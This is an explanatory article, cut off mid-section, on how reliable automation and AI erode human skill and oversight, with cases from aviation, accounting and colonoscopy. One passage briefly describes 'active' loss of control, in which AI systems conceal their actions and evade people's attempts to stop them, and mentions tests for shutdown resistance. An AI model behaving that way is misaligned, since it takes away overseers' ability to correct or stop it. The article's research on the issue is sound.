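# Dependence and loss of control as harms of AI that works well

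## How a system that works can still do harm

Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI), and loss of control to it, are harms that can arise even when an AI system does its job. Most criticism of AI concerns systems that make mistakes, treat one group of people worse than another, or are used to commit crimes. Developers can at least try to fix or prevent these problems. But people also adjust to a system that works well. They stop practising the task it does, plan their work on the assumption that it will be there, and leave more decisions to it. These changes are often sensible, but they can also lead people to lose skills or control that nobody meant to give up.

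*Dependence* is one of three concerns that are easy to confuse. A person or an organisation depends on a system when they can no longer do a task acceptably, or at all, without it. For example, a courier depends on satellite navigation if they have always followed it and cannot finish the round when the phone dies.

Relying on a system can also affect a person's skills. Someone who spelled well at twenty and has relied on automatic correction ever since may spell badly at forty. This decline of a skill through lack of practice is called *deskilling*. A child who has always typed with automatic correction may never learn the spellings, because the software did the work that would have taught the child. This is called *never-skilling*. Some changes in skill are not losses. A writer who gives less attention to spelling may give more to the argument. This shift of practice from one part of a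 task to another is called *skill reallocation*.

The remaining concern is control over decisions. For example, a loan officer might sign off on one of a program's recommendations every minute without seeing how the program scored the applicant. The officer may know lending very well but cannot in practice reach a different decision, and the applicant has little hope of getting a decision reversed. The bank has only nominal *human oversight*, meaning the arrangements by which a person monitors a system and can correct, override or stop it.

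As the loan officer shows, people can lose control without losing skill. A warehouse may depend entirely on its stock software even though every worker can still count boxes, because there are too few workers to count them all. Losing a skill does little harm if people never have to do the task again.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In writing on AI safety, "loss of control" usually means something more dramatic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. To bring that about, a system would have to conceal what it was doing, carry out long plans and evade people's attempts to stop it. In a footnote, the report calls this *active*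 loss of control and distinguishes it from a *passive* kind, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions.

Passive loss of control is the kind that a well-behaved system can produce. People become less able in practice to make, check or reverse decisions, even though the system does what they asked. The loan program would stop if told to, but either nobody is well placed to know when to tell it, or stopping would cost more than the bank is willing to pay. A test for disobedience, such as checking whether a model resists shutdown, would not detect this problem. On the largest scale, the same process becomes what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

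### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of how reliable machinery weakens the people around it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, dealt mainly with industrial plants and took some examples from aircraft cockpits.

The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and so automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machinery and takes over when it goes wrong.

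Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a formerly skilled operator who has spent years watching may be a beginner again. Diagnosing the fault also requires knowledge, which people retrieve well only if they use it often. Bainbridge illustrates this with a school subject that the reader passed an exam in and has not thought about since. The operator also needs a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 or 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

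An operator takes over because something is wrong, so the situation demands unusual skill from a person who has had less practice than normal.

Bainbridge thought it no easier for the operator to just watch the system and call someone else when something goes wrong. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. People also check a system less carefully once it has run acceptably for a long time, a tendency now called *automation complacency*. More fundamentally, Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer to make decisions better than the operator can. The operator therefore has no good standard for judging those decisions, only a general sense of whether they look acceptable.

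The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants depended on these people's skills, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. In the terms above, deskilling comes first, and never-skilling follows when the older staff retire. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Reliability makes the problem worse because operators get less practice when failures are rare.

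Bainbridge based this argument on what psychologists knew about memory and attention, and did not measure a decline in operators at any plant. Some of the studies that the paper reviews point the other way. In a cockpit simulator, pilots kept better control with an autopilot than without one. In another study, pilots reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think, but in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions. The argument also depends on a person having to step in. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised letting the machinery shut itself down, but this is not possible for an aircraft in flight. A system that could also handle the rare emergencies would remove much of the need for emergency skills, but people would be no better able to check its decisions.

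Where the skill does matter, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that wasn't possible, they could practice on a simulator, but Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Some operators seem to have arranged their own practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the staff from switching the process to manual.

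### Why the usual figures miss the change

Employers mostly count output, such as claims settled, parcels delivered or faults found. If staff always work with the system, these counts measure *assisted performance*, which is how well people do the task with the system's help. *Unassisted performance*, which is how well they would do it alone, can fall while assisted performance rises.

Suppose a clerk judges 80 claims in 100 correctly alone and 90 with software. Two years later, the clerk gets 92 right with the software but only 70 without it. A manager who looks only at the monthly figures will see a two-point improvement. Even if the software is unavailable 1% of the time, the clerk's overall average still rises, from 89.9 to about 91.8. The software would have to be unavailable a sixth of the time before the average stopped improving.

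Whether the manager is right to be pleased depends on which claims arrive while the software is down. If they are ordinary claims that can wait until tomorrow, the ten lost points hardly matter. But if the software tends to fail on rare and expensive claims, as in the pattern Bainbridge described, an average that weights every claim equally will hide most of the damage.

Loss of control is even harder to detect from such figures. A supervisor might approve 99% of a program's recommendations because 99% of them are right, or because the supervisor has stopped checking them.

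The direct way to find out whether people depend on an AI system is to take it away for a while and test them without it. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for such "reliance drills". They say the obstacle is that people hand work to AI because it is convenient, and any rule that makes them work without it gives up some of the benefit.

### Where the concern stands in research on AI risk

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put dependence and loss of skill among the systemic risks, under "risks to human autonomy". They define autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, and they treat competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, as its foundation. On that account, a person who cannot judge a question without the system has lost some autonomy,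 even if the system's answers are good.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is thin. The most direct evidence is a clinical study in which doctors who had worked with AI for some months detected less in colonoscopies done without it. Another study, of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. The causation could run the other way, since people who dislike thinking a problem through may turn to AI sooner. Bengio and colleagues want longer studies that can separate a passing adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. They call the possible effects on whole societies highly speculative.

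Specialists do not rank this danger near the top of AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over the five years from late 2025. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which the experts answered anonymously, saw the group's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they knew about; 111 claimed expertise in "overreliance and unsafe use" and 127 in "loss of human agency and autonomy".

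Overreliance ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when each expert picked the three risks that worried them most. Loss of human agency was outside the top five on both measures, so its mean severity was at most 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 5, and at most 21.6% of the experts picked it. For these two risks, as for all the others, the experts on average still saw at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers are based on belief rather than measured frequency, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most.

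Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap between eighth and 20th place may have arisen because experts were reacting to risks outside their own field, or weighing concerns that the severity scale did not fully capture. The second explanation has some support, because the scale covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, and harm to privacy and democratic norms, but not lost skill. An expert who expected a profession to become unable to work unaided would have had to rate that loss by its effect on things like deaths, money or rights.

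The category also combines different problems. Its definition of overreliance includes emotional attachment to chatbots, unsafe use in medical emergencies and criminals exploiting people's trust. One expert defended a high rating by citing lawyers who had taken AI-invented material into court, but in that case the system failed. Another expert's comment was more relevant to systems that work, saying that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". The 20th place is therefore weak evidence about dependence on such systems.

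Technical researchers have given the subject even less attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for safety topics by keyword in technical documents published between 2022 and 2025 by the developers of seven leading model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They found that developers regularly considered discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and false information, but distinctly underplayed deskilling and addiction. They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine-learning and language-technology conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, 10 concerned threats to cognition or mental health, and none concerned deskilling.

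The count suggests that the people who build and test the models rarely study deskilling. It does not show that nobody does, because a keyword search will miss a paper that treats the same problem in other words, and a study of doctors or pilots would more naturally appear in a medical or aviation journal than at a machine-learning conference. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five reasons for this neglect, which they describe as largely their own perception: regulation directs companies towards other harms, companies have little commercial incentive to address deskilling, it is hard to identify, researchers prefer problems where progress comes quickly, and universities follow industry's agenda. The third reason seems the most basic, because a tester cannot find a lost skill in a single answer from a model, as they could an insult or a bomb recipe.

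### How well is "well"?

No system works perfectly, but for Bainbridge's argument a system need only be good enough that people stop practising and stop checking. When such a system still makes mistakes, the effects of dependence combine with those of ordinary error. One of the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues observed that because generative AI is nearly accurate, users lose their suspicion over time and then trust it where it makes large errors. The tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong is called *automation bias*. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Better software would have prevented those particular mistakes, but it would also have given participants less reason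 to check the suggestions.

One way to test a supposed case of dependence is to ask whether the harm would shrink if the system made fewer errors. The answer varies widely between uses of AI. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line is about as reliable as anything can be, so whatever people lose by relying on it does not come from mistakes in the proof. An autopilot flies dependably for years but may hand control back to the pilot in the few minutes when conditions are worst. When a chatbot advises someone on whether to leave a marriage, it is hard even to say what a correct answer would be.

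## Airline pilots and accountants after years of dependable automation

Airline pilots worked with dependable automation for decades before today's AI arrived, and some accountants had done so for more than ten years. Their software followed fixed rules and was far simpler than a modern AI model. But these cases show how skilled workers fare after having reliable help for much of a career, which studies of modern AI cannot yet show.

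### Which flying skills last

Several automated systems in an airliner take over different skills from the pilots. The *autopilot* moves the controls and the *autothrottle* sets the engine power. The *flight director* calculates how the aircraft should pitch and bank and displays this as bars on the main screen, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow them. The *flight management computer* stores the route the pilots enter before departure and guides the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. An alerting system detects and announces faults.

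Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested pilots with and without cockpit automation. The 16 volunteers all flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and had an average of 17,844 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew a 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre, into an airport that most of them had never used. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real copilot, gave no advice and did not point out problems.

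The researchers had reason to expect different results for different skills. In a 1971 experiment, pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had faded. Airline pilots never stop flying, so they can maintain these skills by switching systems off now and then, and by following the computer's work closely enough to know what it should do next.

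To test handling, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director's bars, and by hand from the basic instruments alone. To save time, they used the autopilot only for the arrival. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or far enough off course for the needle to reach the end of its scale.

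| Phase of flight and type of error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Approach: left or right of the runway's centreline | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
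| Approach: above or below the descent path | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

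The only statistically significant difference was in speed control during the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away with a lot to do at once. (One sentence in the paper gives the higher error rate to the pilots using the flight director, but the paper's table, used here, shows the opposite.) Casner and colleagues concluded that scanning and handling were rusty but largely intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. With so few pilots, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate decline.

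The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons on the ground. In this older method, the pilot has to reset the equipment at each waypoint. All 16 had learned it thoroughly in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it. After that, four failed to make a descent they had just read off the chart and spoken aloud. Seven misjudged by at least two nautical miles the point at which a pilot who cannot land must give up the approach. Three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this sort.

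Because the pilots could still work the equipment, Casner and colleagues attributed the errors to a failure to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what had to happen next. The computer and its map display normally do most of this for pilots.

The pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and then made instruments fail. When the pilot's own altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Only nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. In the last test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots eventually worked out the problem, but 15 also trusted the false speed long enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control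 column. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others set it off between four and 13 times.

An experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), but they handled the aircraft no worse. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that thinking skills fade in pilots who stop following what the computer does. The correlations are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that some pilots are less attentive than others whatever the equipment.

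A larger weakness of the study is that nobody had tested these pilots 20 years earlier. The evidence that they once did better is the results from 1971 and the pilots' own memory of their training. Losing the ability to navigate by radio beacon also weakens a pilot's check on the automation, because noticing that somebody has typed the wrong waypoint into the computer takes the same sense of position. This matters even though airlines might decide that they can do without navigation by radio beacon. Bainbridge had expected both manual skill and working knowledge to fade in people who only watch a machine, and these results support the point about knowledge more strongly.

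### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the pilots of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris faced much the same problem as the pilots in the last simulator test. The official account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10 a.m., while the captain was resting outside the cockpit, the autopilot disconnected. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The two copilots only had to hold a steady pitch and power until the readings came back.

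Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed, and within a minute it was outside the limits in which it could fly. It then stalled, because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the captain did not recognise the stall either when he came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

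The BEA described something closer to never-skilling, where pilots never acquire a skill, than to deskilling, where they lose one. Neither copilot had trained in flight for manual handling at high altitude, or for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. Routine cruising flight gave them no chance to build the skill, and the investigators wrote that the training of the time did not fill the gap left by "the non-existence of manual flying at high ...".

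The aircraft's instruments also misled the crew. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. The stall warning depended on a measurement that the computers rejected at very low speeds, so it stopped and started while the aircraft was still stalled. The crew received no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The BEA also blamed poor coordination between the copilots and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents with the same probes. Better flying would probably have saved the aircraft, but so might better displays or probes that did not ice up. The accident shows that a sudden handover can overwhelm a qualified crew, but not how much of the fault lay with years of automated flight.

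The courts took much longer to decide who was responsible for the missing training. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, overturning a 2023 acquittal, and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (France 24, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). It held that Air France had failed to train its pilots for iced-up probes, and that Airbus had underestimated the problem and not properly informed the airlines. Air France's lawyer, Pascal Weil, had said during the appeal trial that the airline had the means to provide high-altitude training but sincerely believed it was unnecessary. Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

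### How much should pilots fly by hand?

In 2019 the United States, together with Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago, submitted a paper called *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency* to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. The four countries asked ICAO to find out how common automation dependency was worldwide, define the manual skills that pilots need, and recommend ways to maintain them. They wrote that greater use of automation had improved safety but was probably depriving pilots of practice.

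Their most striking figure, from US research, is that a manual flying error caused or contributed to 92% of the accidents worldwide between 2009 and 2016 that involved management of the flight path. But errors at the controls are bound to be common in such accidents, because by definition the aircraft did not go where it should have. The figure also leaves out the flights on which pilots took over and landed safely, and without those nobody can tell how often a handover goes wrong or whether that has become more common.

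The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since published detailed advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022). It reports that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually the take-off and landing. The FAA recommends that airlines let them do more, including whole departures and arrivals from time to time and potentially an entire flight, if the captain judges the weather, traffic and crew suitable. It advises against fixed quotas of hand-flown hours unless an airline has scientific evidence for them. This advice is voluntary, but US rules require airline pilots to train in certain manually flown manoeuvres, including stall recovery and flight without reliable airspeed, the two skills the crew of Air France 447 had most needed.

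The FAA also found in accident and incident reports that when something unusual happens, pilots' errors in manual flying tend to come from weak thinking skills. That matches what Casner and colleagues saw in the simulator, so ten minutes of following the flight director's bars on a clear day may exercise the wrong skill. Casner and colleagues doubted that this kind of practice keeps instrument scanning sharp. Ordinary refresher training did not obviously help with faults either. Pilots who said their airline had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better in the three failures than those who said it did not, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar cases.

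The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to provide manual practice but calls for a careful assessment of when pilots may do it with passengers on board. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height. EASA did not think the problem serious enough for a binding safety directive.

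A recent survey suggests why voluntary advice may not change much. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that a company called IDT questioned training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Thirty per cent admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Most favoured practice on ordinary flights, but respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid it, and that pilots avoid it because the airline's monitoring software may flag an imprecise manual approach. In data from one large airline outside Europe, IDT found that 25 to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The survey was small and asked managers for their impressions, so it doesn't justify the word "crisis". But the worry about monitoring is plausible, since a pilot who practises will at first look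 worse in the airline's records than one who doesn't.

The strongest reason for caution here is that flying has become much safer as cockpit automation has spread. Better engines, weather radar and training also contributed, but EASA attributes a substantial share of the improvement to automation, because it carries out routine procedures more precisely and leaves less room for error. Pilots in the simulator also did better with the autopilot on arrival, missing one assigned altitude in 48 with it and five in 48 without it, although a difference of that size could be chance.

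Automation can make flying safer even as it weakens pilots' skills. Suppose it prevents 20 accidents, and lost skill causes two others. Passengers are much better off, so nobody should want to remove the autopilot. The airline still has to ask whether extra training could prevent those two accidents, and whether practicing hand-flying with passengers on board would cause more trouble than it prevents. Simulator practice avoids that risk, but crews usually know what is coming, which the BEA considered a serious limitation after Air France 447.

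### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The accountants lost their software because their employer, a Finnish IT services provider with almost 1,000 staff, stopped using it, not because it failed in an emergency. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines what happened next.

The software handled fixed assets, such as machines and computers, which a business keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its useful life. In the simplest case, a machine that costs €10,000 and lasts five years counts as an expense of €2,000 a year. The calculation gets harder if the company sells the machine in its third year or upgrades it, or if the tax rules require a different schedule from the one in the published accounts. Keeping track of all this for every asset is intricate work, and the software did nearly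 all of it for over a decade.

In 2015 the company decided to replace this program and its general accounting system with one new system, which did not automate fixed assets. The accountants now had to calculate depreciation themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found that they had lost some of the expertise to do it. They were unsure how to do tasks the software used to handle, thought mistakes were likely, and had to relearn complicated procedures. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* goes further, reporting that the accountants could not complete the task without the software and that this caused major problems for clients.

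Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing *what* from knowing *how*. An accountant may know what it means to write off an asset but not how to do it. People can explain the first kind of knowledge fairly easily, but the second is hard to put into words and comes mostly from doing the work. Nobody noticed the loss, perhaps because the accountants could still talk competently about fixed assets, and no one had to find out whether they could do the work themselves as long as the software ran.

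A follow-up paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes how such a loss builds up. The software produces good figures month after month, so the accountants rely on it for more of the work. This reliance makes both the staff and the company complacent, and the company sees no reason to pay for training in a task that a program already does.

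Complacent workers then become less mindful of the task in three ways. They lose track of what is happening, such as which rule the program has applied to an asset and why. They stop maintaining their competence. They also assess the output less carefully, so that a depreciation figure goes into the accounts because the program produced it. Each of these erodes skill, and the loss of skill makes workers rely more on the software. An accountant who is no longer sure how to calculate the figure has more reason to leave it to the software and is less able to tell when the software is wrong. Nothing within this cycle stops it, because workers and managers may never notice that skill is being lost.

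*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* acknowledges that businesses must let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology. Losing a skill becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. For example, the law can hold accountants responsible for the tax reports they prepare. A serious error can raise the company's tax bill and, in extreme cases, send the accountant to prison.

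The evidence comes from interviews at one company. For the 2018 paper, the researchers spoke to 16 people between late 2016 and spring 2017, after the software had gone, and only two of the accountants who brought it up worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived or while it was running. They were also handling a heavier workload while using an unfamiliar accounting system, so some of their difficulties would have troubled people whose skills were fresh. Earlier research is divided. Several studies of auditors found that long use of decision software reduced their knowledge, but a study of business-planning systems found no deskilling. Another study found that workers knew less about the task and more about the software, which is closer to skill reallocation.

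The accountants' own manager drew a milder conclusion. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught the team off guard. That is a reasonable view. The expertise still existed in Finland, at the software's supplier, which sold advice on fixed assets along with the licence. The company could have kept paying for both, much as it might pay for a lawyer, but it could not safely drop the supplier and assume that its own staff still knew the work. The people who decided to change systems apparently did not know that they were also giving up the company's ability to do the task.

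### Do organisations lose capacity faster than people?

Rinta-Kahila blames this on how companies make decisions. A firm with quarterly or annual targets can see the hours a program saves, but the loss of expertise remains abstract until something goes wrong. An undated essay in Social Europe, an online magazine on politics and economics, extends the argument to AI in ministries, courts and regulators, and concludes that institutions lose their abilities faster than individuals do.

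The essay starts from a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes each a day. If a department can produce the same output with fewer people, somebody will propose cutting staff. The junior posts go first, because AI can most easily match what junior staff produce. But junior staff also learn by doing this work. They draft routine briefings, a senior colleague corrects them, and after some years they can tell a sound briefing from one that only reads well. A department without juniors can run for a long time on the judgement of its senior staff, and the shortage appears only when those people leave. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the second generation of plant operators, but a department that cuts its junior posts may not have a second generation.

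The essay gives two reasons why organisations are worse placed than individuals to correct overdependence on a tool. The first is that a person can feel that they rely on it too heavily and decide to stop, but an organisation's dependence appears in its accounts as a saving. The second is that nobody in the organisation is accountable for the lost ability. The manager who automates a team meets a budget target and the executive who approves it has a better quarter, but nobody's objectives include making sure the team could still work without the system in five years.

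The claim about junior staff has some support. Matt Beane, a management researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, observes that senior programmers often work faster and better with AI, but that the same systems can harm younger workers, who learn by collaborating with experts.

The comparison with individuals is weaker. People do not reliably notice their own skills slipping. The Finnish accountants did not speak up before 2015, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that workers can be as unaware of the loss as their managers. Organisations also have remedies that a person lacks, such as hiring someone who still has the skill, keeping written procedures, or assigning a few people to go on doing the work by hand. The essay does not measure how quickly an institution and its staff decline, so "faster" is a conjecture.

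The point about responsibility is stronger, although aviation complicates it. Airlines answer to regulators, and sometimes to courts, for their pilots' training. But Air France was convicted almost 17 years after the crash, and it is contesting the conviction. A manager setting next year's training budget is unlikely to give much weight to the threat of a judgment that distant. Some airlines also still forbid pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, although the essay claims that aviation has learned its lesson and now keeps them doing so. Aviation has the most experience of the problem and the most visible disasters, yet it has solved the problem only in part, so a ministry probably won't solve it without deliberate effort.

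### A dependency index

As a remedy, an essay in Social Europe proposes that organisations regularly test what their people can do without the system and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance, which the essay calls a *dependency index*. This goes further than the reliance drills that Bengio and colleagues mention, because managers could follow the index over time alongside their output figures. Jacob Sherson and Janet Rafner, researchers at Aarhus University, similarly want organisations to track human capacity as well as technical capacity.

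A single number for the gap between assisted and unassisted scores would mislead, however. For the claims clerk in the earlier example, who got worse alone but slightly better with software, the index rises from 10 to 22, as it should. But in an office where clerks still get 80 claims in 100 right alone and better software has raised their assisted score to 99, the index is 19, almost as high, although the clerks have lost no skill. And if both scores fall by ten points, the index does not change. An organisation would do better to track the unassisted score and compare it with the same people's score before the system arrived and with the lowest score at which the work is still acceptable. New recruits have no earlier score, so only the minimum standard can reveal never-skilling among them.

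The choice of test matters just as much. An airline that tested the 16 pilots only on handling would have found little wrong and missed alarming problems with their navigation. People also do better on tests they expect. The FAA warns that many compulsory hand-flying exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's true level, and recommends adding unexpected ones. A useful index would therefore have to include unannounced tests of the awkward parts of a job.

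Testing people's unaided work is feasible where the work has right answers and mistakes in the test hurt no one. Accountants could recalculate last year's depreciation by hand, and pilots have simulators. The index would be hardest to calculate for the work the essay most wants to protect, the advice officials give to ministers. The wording of that advice can decide which options seem possible, and the essay points out that no later fact shows whether the advice was right. Senior colleagues could mark the unaided drafts, but their marks would be matters of opinion, and after some years those colleagues might also be relying on the system.

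Individual scores are also little guide to whether an organisation could keep working without its software. Ten accountants might each be able to value an asset correctly by hand and still need three months to get through a register that the software processes overnight. To find out, a company would have to switch the software off for a whole department, long enough for work to pile up, and count what got done. Few managers will volunteer for this, because the cost falls in the current quarter. Someone with authority over them, such as a regulator or an auditor, would have to require it, as aviation regulators already require pilots to show that they can fly without the autopilot.

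## Colonoscopy: doctors' detection rates when the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy is one of the few jobs with existing data on how well people work without AI. Doctors record what they find in every examination, and some clinics use AI only on certain days, so researchers can compare doctors' results with AI, without it, and before it was introduced. This research includes the best-known evidence that AI weakens a professional skill, as well as several studies that found no such effect.

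### How doctors and software look for growths

A doctor doing a colonoscopy passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor is looking mainly for polyps, which are small growths on the lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer over the years, so the doctor removes them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single examination, either because the adenomas never come into view or because the doctor doesn't recognise them on the screen.

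Detection software mainly helps with the second problem. It analyses the live camera picture and marks anything that looks like a polyp, usually with a coloured box. The doctor still steers the camera, decides whether the box contains a polyp, and has to find any polyps the software misses.

The usual measure of a doctor's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%, and doctors in the United States now aim for 35%.

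In randomised trials, the software usually raises the share of examinations in which doctors find adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which this share was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Results from ordinary practice are less consistent. At Stanford, where Zhou works, the share in a three-month trial was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without, and the clinic stopped using the software.

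### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so their equipment automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from about three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

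The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be small or large.

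The fall of six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, though some accounts call it a fall of 6%. The study did not include any inexperienced doctors, but *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, wrongly describes the decline as greatest among less experienced doctors.

In the months after installation, the same centres also did 734 colonoscopies with the AI on and found adenomas in 25.3% of them. This was higher than the rate without AI in the same period, though the difference could be due to chance, and no higher than the doctors' rate without AI the previous autumn.

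### Other explanations for the fall

These three percentages do not by themselves show that the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The figures would look the same if something unrelated to AI had lowered the detection rate by six points in every examination that winter and the software had then raised it by three.

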